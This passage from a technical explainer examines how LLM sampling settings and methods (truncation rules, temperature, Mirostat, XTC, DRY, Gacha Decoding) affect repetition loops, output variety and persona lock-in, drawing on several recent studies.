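Truncation can also distort comparisons between base and post-trained models. In the review example, a top-p of 0.95 would leave the base model's choices unchanged, because neither option reaches 95% by itself. The chat model's positive option does, so the sampler would remove the negative option and the model would never write a negative review, even at T = 1. Peeperkorn and colleagues used this top-p for every model, so some of the difference they measured may have come from the sampler removing more alternatives from the instruction-tuned versions. Repeating the comparison without truncation would show how much of the difference came from the models' own probabilities.

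## Ways to weaken the effect, and what they cost

Sampling at T = 1 without truncation removes the sampler's bias, so no persona gains weight on average unless the model's own predictions drift. But it also selects more poor tokens, and how much this matters depends on the model.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, compared samplers on structured writing tasks such as lists, tables and JSON, a text format for data. Each model wrote 360 responses of up to 3,000 tokens with each sampler. The recommended settings were T = 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 or 0.9, plus a top-k of 20 for Qwen3-4B:

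| Sampler | Qwen3-4B, responses that looped to the limit | Llama-3.1-8B, responses that looped to the limit | Qwen3-4B, share of requested items produced | Llama-3.1-8B, share of requested items produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 59 | 54 | 34% | 66% |
| T = 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 | – | – |
| T = 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 | 40% | 47% |

Removing truncation helped Llama somewhat and Qwen hardly at all. Also returning the temperature to 1 stopped all of Llama's endless loops, but Llama then produced far fewer of the items the prompts asked for.

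Chen and Wang also repeated short passages up to 200 times in the contexts of eleven models and calculated the chance of leaving each loop. With a top-p of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages had no possible exit during the last ten repetitions, while unbiased sampling always left one. At this setting, a token excludes every alternative once its probability reaches 90%, and applying a temperature of 0.7 first lowers that threshold to about 82%. Removing truncation at T = 0.6 prevented so few endless loops because the exits it restored were still too unlikely to be taken often in a text of 3,000 tokens.

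### Temperatures above 1

A temperature above 1 biases the result in the opposite direction. In the hotel review, the terse reviewer starts with a weight of 0.60, but after one word at T = 2 the expected weight is 0.55, because the sampler picks "good" too rarely and the gushing reviewer's "amazing" too often. It also picks other unlikely words too often, including ones that don't make sense.

Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, measured this second problem in 29 open-weight models. One of the rules they tested, top-nσ, keeps every token whose logit is within n standard deviations of the highest logit. Temperature divides the logits and their standard deviation by the same number, so it never changes this candidate set. The table gives the median number of tokens that each rule kept when the software applied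 temperature first:

| Rule | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p at 0.9 | 2 | about 90,000 |
| Min-p at 0.1 | 1 | 14 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 |

In another test, three Qwen3.5 models worked as coding agents on 100 real software issues. At T = 2 with top-p, they solved none, because their commands turned into garbled text within a few turns. With top-nσ at the same temperature, the three models solved 46, 53 and 62 issues. At T = 1, the choice of truncation rule made little difference.

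Three of the researchers, Nguyen, Roush and Shwartz-Ziv, also co-wrote the paper that introduced min-p. Nguyen and colleagues claimed there that min-p improves both the quality and the variety of text. The newer results don't especially favour min-p, since top-nσ, another group's method, held up better at high temperatures.

Top-nσ keeps text coherent at T = 2 partly because it leaves a median of one token to sample from, so temperature has no effect in at least half of the steps. In the hotel review, top-nσ keeps only "good" and "lovely", which gives the terse reviewer an expected weight of 0.68 at T = 1 and 0.64 at T = 2. Both are above the starting weight of 0.60, so the higher temperature only partly offsets the bias from truncation.

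Applying temperature after truncation has a similar advantage. Roush and colleagues had another language model score long stories from 1 to 10. Stories written with min-p kept their quality up to T = 3 when truncation came first, but their score fell to little more than 1 in the usual order. Truncating first lets a user even out the chances of several plausible openings without admitting nonsense, but a persona still can't appear if truncation has removed its opening words.

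In another test, ten models had to write 16,000 tokens of fiction without stopping. At T = 1, the stories' quality scores fell from about 5 at the start to about 2.5 at the end under every truncation rule. If feedback from truncation caused most of this decline, stricter rules should have made it steeper. The test is weak evidence about personas, however, because it measured only quality, and preventing a model from ending its story could also make the text worse.

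### Samplers that react to predictable text

Some samplers adjust themselves as the text becomes more predictable. *Mirostat*, a 2021 paper by Basu and colleagues, describes a version of top-k that aims for a chosen perplexity:

1. The user sets a target for how surprising the text should be.
2. The sampler draws a token from the k most likely ones.
3. It compares how surprising that token was with the target.
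4. If the text is too predictable, the sampler increases k. If the text is too surprising, it reduces k.

The experiments behind this rule are also evidence of feedback. At low values of k or p, perplexity fell as the text got longer and the text became repetitive, a pattern that Basu and colleagues call the "boredom trap". Direct narrowing alone would have made the text predictable from the start, without making it steadily more so.

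Mirostat counteracts direct narrowing when it detects this symptom, but it doesn't remove the words that made the model so confident. At most, it can raise k to include the whole vocabulary. That gives unbiased sampling, which would rarely leave a well-established loop in any one cycle. If one persona already has nearly all the weight, a larger k mostly admits more of that persona's own rarer words.

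Breakruns, a sampler by the pseudonymous programmer nostalgebraist, changes the temperature instead:

1. It starts at a base temperature.
2. Each time it picks the model's most likely token, it raises the temperature slightly.
3. When it picks any other token, it returns to the base temperature.

Suppose the base temperature is 0.5, each token in a loop raises it by 0.01, and each of those tokens leads its only competitor by a logit gap of 6. The chance of leaving the loop at each token starts at 0.0006%. After 50 tokens the temperature is 1 and the chance is 0.25%. After 150 tokens the temperature is 2 and the chance is 4.7%. Because the temperature can rise above 1, Breakruns, unlike Mirostat, can make text more random than unbiased sampling would.

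However, Breakruns treats a loop the same as a long stretch in which each next word really is obvious, such as a famous quotation. It also leaves the repeated text in the context, as did Farid's controllers, which removed loops but not repetition. Its creator considered it the best sampler they had tried, but that impression didn't come from a controlled comparison.

### Excluding the likeliest tokens

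XTC, short for "exclude top choices", sometimes removes the likeliest tokens and leaves the unlikely ones in place. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *XTC*, give the rule as follows:

1. Find every token with a probability above a fixed floor, such as 10%.
2. If there are fewer than two, change nothing.
3. Otherwise, with a chosen probability, remove all of these tokens except the least likely.
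4. Rescale the remaining probabilities and draw a token.

The rule acts on direct narrowing. It does not use the text the model has already written, although the words it selects affect later predictions as usual.

In the hotel review, "good", "lovely" and "amazing" are all above a 10% floor. If XTC removes the first two, "amazing" has a 60% chance, "clean" 28% and "small" 12%. The terse reviewer's expected weight then falls from 0.60 to 0.36, or to 0.48 if the removal happens only half the time. XTC can therefore reverse the bias of a low temperature and favour the less likely persona.

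If XTC removes the top choices at every step, it may prevent either persona from taking over. Picking the most likely remaining word each time gives "amazing, amazing, good, good, amazing", and the terse reviewer's weight moves from 0.60 to 0.20, 0.04, 0.13, 0.34 and then 0.08. This avoids lock-in, but the review no longer has a consistent voice.

Weidmann and colleagues tested XTC on four models and found that it raised the share of unique two-word sequences within a text by 11% to 15%. With Gemma 3 27B, stories from the same prompt also differed more in meaning. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of texts, judges rated the XTC version more creative 62.3% of the time.

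XTC also appears to impair instruction-following less than a high temperature does. Llama 3.3 70B lost at most 1.7 percentage points on an instruction-following test with moderate XTC settings, which kept most of the gain in variety. It lost 8.8 points at a temperature high enough to match a chosen level of variety. XTC's inventor is one of the paper's two lead authors, so an independent replication would be useful. None of the tests measured whether a text kept the same narrator throughout.

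### Penalising repeated phrases

DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", acts on one kind of feedback, in which the model copies its own earlier text word for word. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, describe a penalty that grows with the length of the copied passage. With the default settings in llama.cpp, it works like this:

1. For each candidate token, find earlier places where the same token followed the same words as now.
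2. Count the tokens in the longest matching passage, n.
3. If n is at least 2, subtract 0.8 × 1.75^(n − 2) from the candidate's logit.
4. Stop each match at a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, and never penalise these characters.

A match of three tokens reduces the logit by 1.4, and a match of eight reduces it by 23. The penalty soon exceeds the median gap of 3.63 that Farid measured in the twentieth cycle of GPT-2's loops.

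Weidmann and colleagues tested DRY on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. DRY reduced the share of steps that extended a repeated passage of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. A control that changed the logits equally often, but regardless of repetition, reduced it only to 12.1%, so the improvement came from targeting repetition rather than from adding randomness.

DRY is weak on structured text because the characters that stop a match appear often. Chen and Wang found 199 loops that persisted despite DRY in six models. None contained more than seven tokens in a row without one of those characters, so the penalty never grew large enough to break them. Chen and Wang added a second penalty based on how many times a continuation had already occurred. Across 1,800 structured responses, the number of loops that reached the length limit fell from 150 to 0.

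The two groups disagree about whether DRY makes models worse at mathematics. Weidmann and colleagues found no measurable loss for Llama-3-70B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Chen and Wang report losses of 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on GSM8K and a harder mathematics test, where a solution often has to reuse the same expression. The groups used different models, which may explain the difference. When users asked for exact repetition, DRY reduced the success rate from above 90% to about 10%.

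DRY also affects personas that use fixed phrases. Suppose the hotel review already contains "The room was good" and the model has written "The room was" again, with the terse reviewer's weight at 0.84. Because three tokens match, DRY reduces the chance of "good" from 62% to 29%. The other words are, on average, evidence against the terse reviewer, so its expected weight falls to 0.75. If a user wants a character with a catchphrase, DRY may gradually replace the character as well as the phrase.

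A paraphrase doesn't trigger the penalty. If the model wrote "The room was fine" and "The bed was good", the terse reviewer persona could still become more likely with every sentence.

### Choosing the persona first

Choosing the persona before the model starts writing avoids most of these trade-offs. A program picks a persona at random with the intended frequency, names it in the prompt and then has the model write at a low temperature. In the example of personas A and B, greedy decoding from a neutral prompt always leads to A. If the program names A in 60% of prompts and B in the rest, the texts settle on A and B in the same proportions, as long as each persona is stable at that temperature.

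The method restores the right mix of personas, but the low temperature still makes each one overuse its most likely words. Under greedy decoding, A always says "a" instead of 80% of the time, and B always says "b" instead of 70%.

Stating the persona more firmly in the prompt doesn't help much if the persona is unstable. In the earlier three-word language, greedy decoding overturned a 99% weight for A in six words. If the prompt gave A 99.9%, it would take nine.

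The user also has to know the right frequencies. For a simulated survey, they could come from a census. When no such figures exist, the user could sample the opening at T = 1 and lower the temperature once the opening has largely settled who is speaking. With A and B, 78% of runs settle on A if greedy decoding begins after two words sampled at T = 1, 63% if it begins after five, and 60% if it begins after ten. Real personas may take many more words to distinguish.

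Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, extend the idea from personas to the whole plan of a response:

1. The model lists the decisions it needs to make, such as a story's setting, characters and narrator.
2. For the first decision, it lists several distinct options.
3. A random number generator picks one, with equal chances.
4. The model lists options for the next decision in light of the choices so far, and the process repeats.
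5. The model proposes several complete plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the response.

They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different responses a set contains. To stop nonsense from counting as variety, they excluded responses well below the model's usual quality. The table gives results for GPT-OSS-120B, with 128 responses to each prompt:

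| Method | Open-ended chat | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, T = 1 | 2.41 | 5.25 |
| T = 3, top-k = 10 | 3.28 | 3.07 |
| T = 5, top-k = 20 | 2.15 | 0.03 |
| Gacha Decoding | 10.08 | 9.44 |

When Claude Opus 4.8 chose from its own lists without the random number generator, its score for chat fell from 10.61 to 5.34, because it tended to pick options near the middle. With the generator, three other models' responses stayed varied even under greedy decoding, and were often more varied than other methods' responses at ordinary temperatures. This second result is the best evidence that stating random choices in the context can replace much of the variety that a low temperature removes.

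Verbalized Sampling, which another group introduced in 2025, prompts the model to list several possible responses with their probabilities in one output. Like GPT-4.1's simulated groups of 20 people, these lists can stay varied at a low temperature. But Geng and colleagues found that list-based methods lost much of their variety under greedy decoding, where repeating the same request can no longer produce a different list.

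On chat prompts with Claude Opus 4.8, about 12 responses from Gacha Decoding covered as many kinds of answer as 256 from Verbalized Sampling. It took about 23 to match 256 responses from prompts that each named a random persona. A stated persona evidently leaves much of a response's content undecided. However, each Gacha response takes several rounds of listing and choosing, so using fewer responses doesn't necessarily mean less computation.

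Gacha Decoding gives each option an equal chance, which suits brainstorming better than simulation. If the options were personas A and B, it would produce 50% of each instead of 60% A and 40% B, and a very rare persona would appear as often as a common one. Weighting the options would fix this if the user knew the right frequencies.

For some models, the prompt may be the only practical way to influence variety. Geng and colleagues report that users can't change the temperature of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 when the models are set to reason before answering.

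### When a stable persona is the aim

Lock-in is sometimes desirable, for example when an assistant should stay in character. Suppose the assistant persona starts with a weight of 0.95 and the text keeps providing evidence about who is speaking. Under unbiased sampling, about 5% of very long texts would eventually settle on a different persona. A low temperature would usually reduce that share, so removing the sampler's bias would make the assistant less reliable.

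The best temperature may therefore depend on a conversation's purpose. In *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, Kong and Lin (2026) trained a small network to recognise a prompt's social setting from the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B. A formula then sets the temperature, from 0.3 for rigorous discussions to 1.5 for playful ones.

With this method, characters in simulated social interactions achieved 80.2% of their goals, compared with 78.0% at a fixed temperature of 0.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. At a fixed temperature of 1.5, they achieved 69.9%. Kong and Lin measured whether the characters reached their goals, not whether they stayed in character.

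A lower temperature doesn't always make a persona more stable. An assistant with a varied way of speaking could lose its character at a very low setting, as persona A did in the three-word language. Its developer would need to test whether the character lasts through a long conversation at the chosen temperature.
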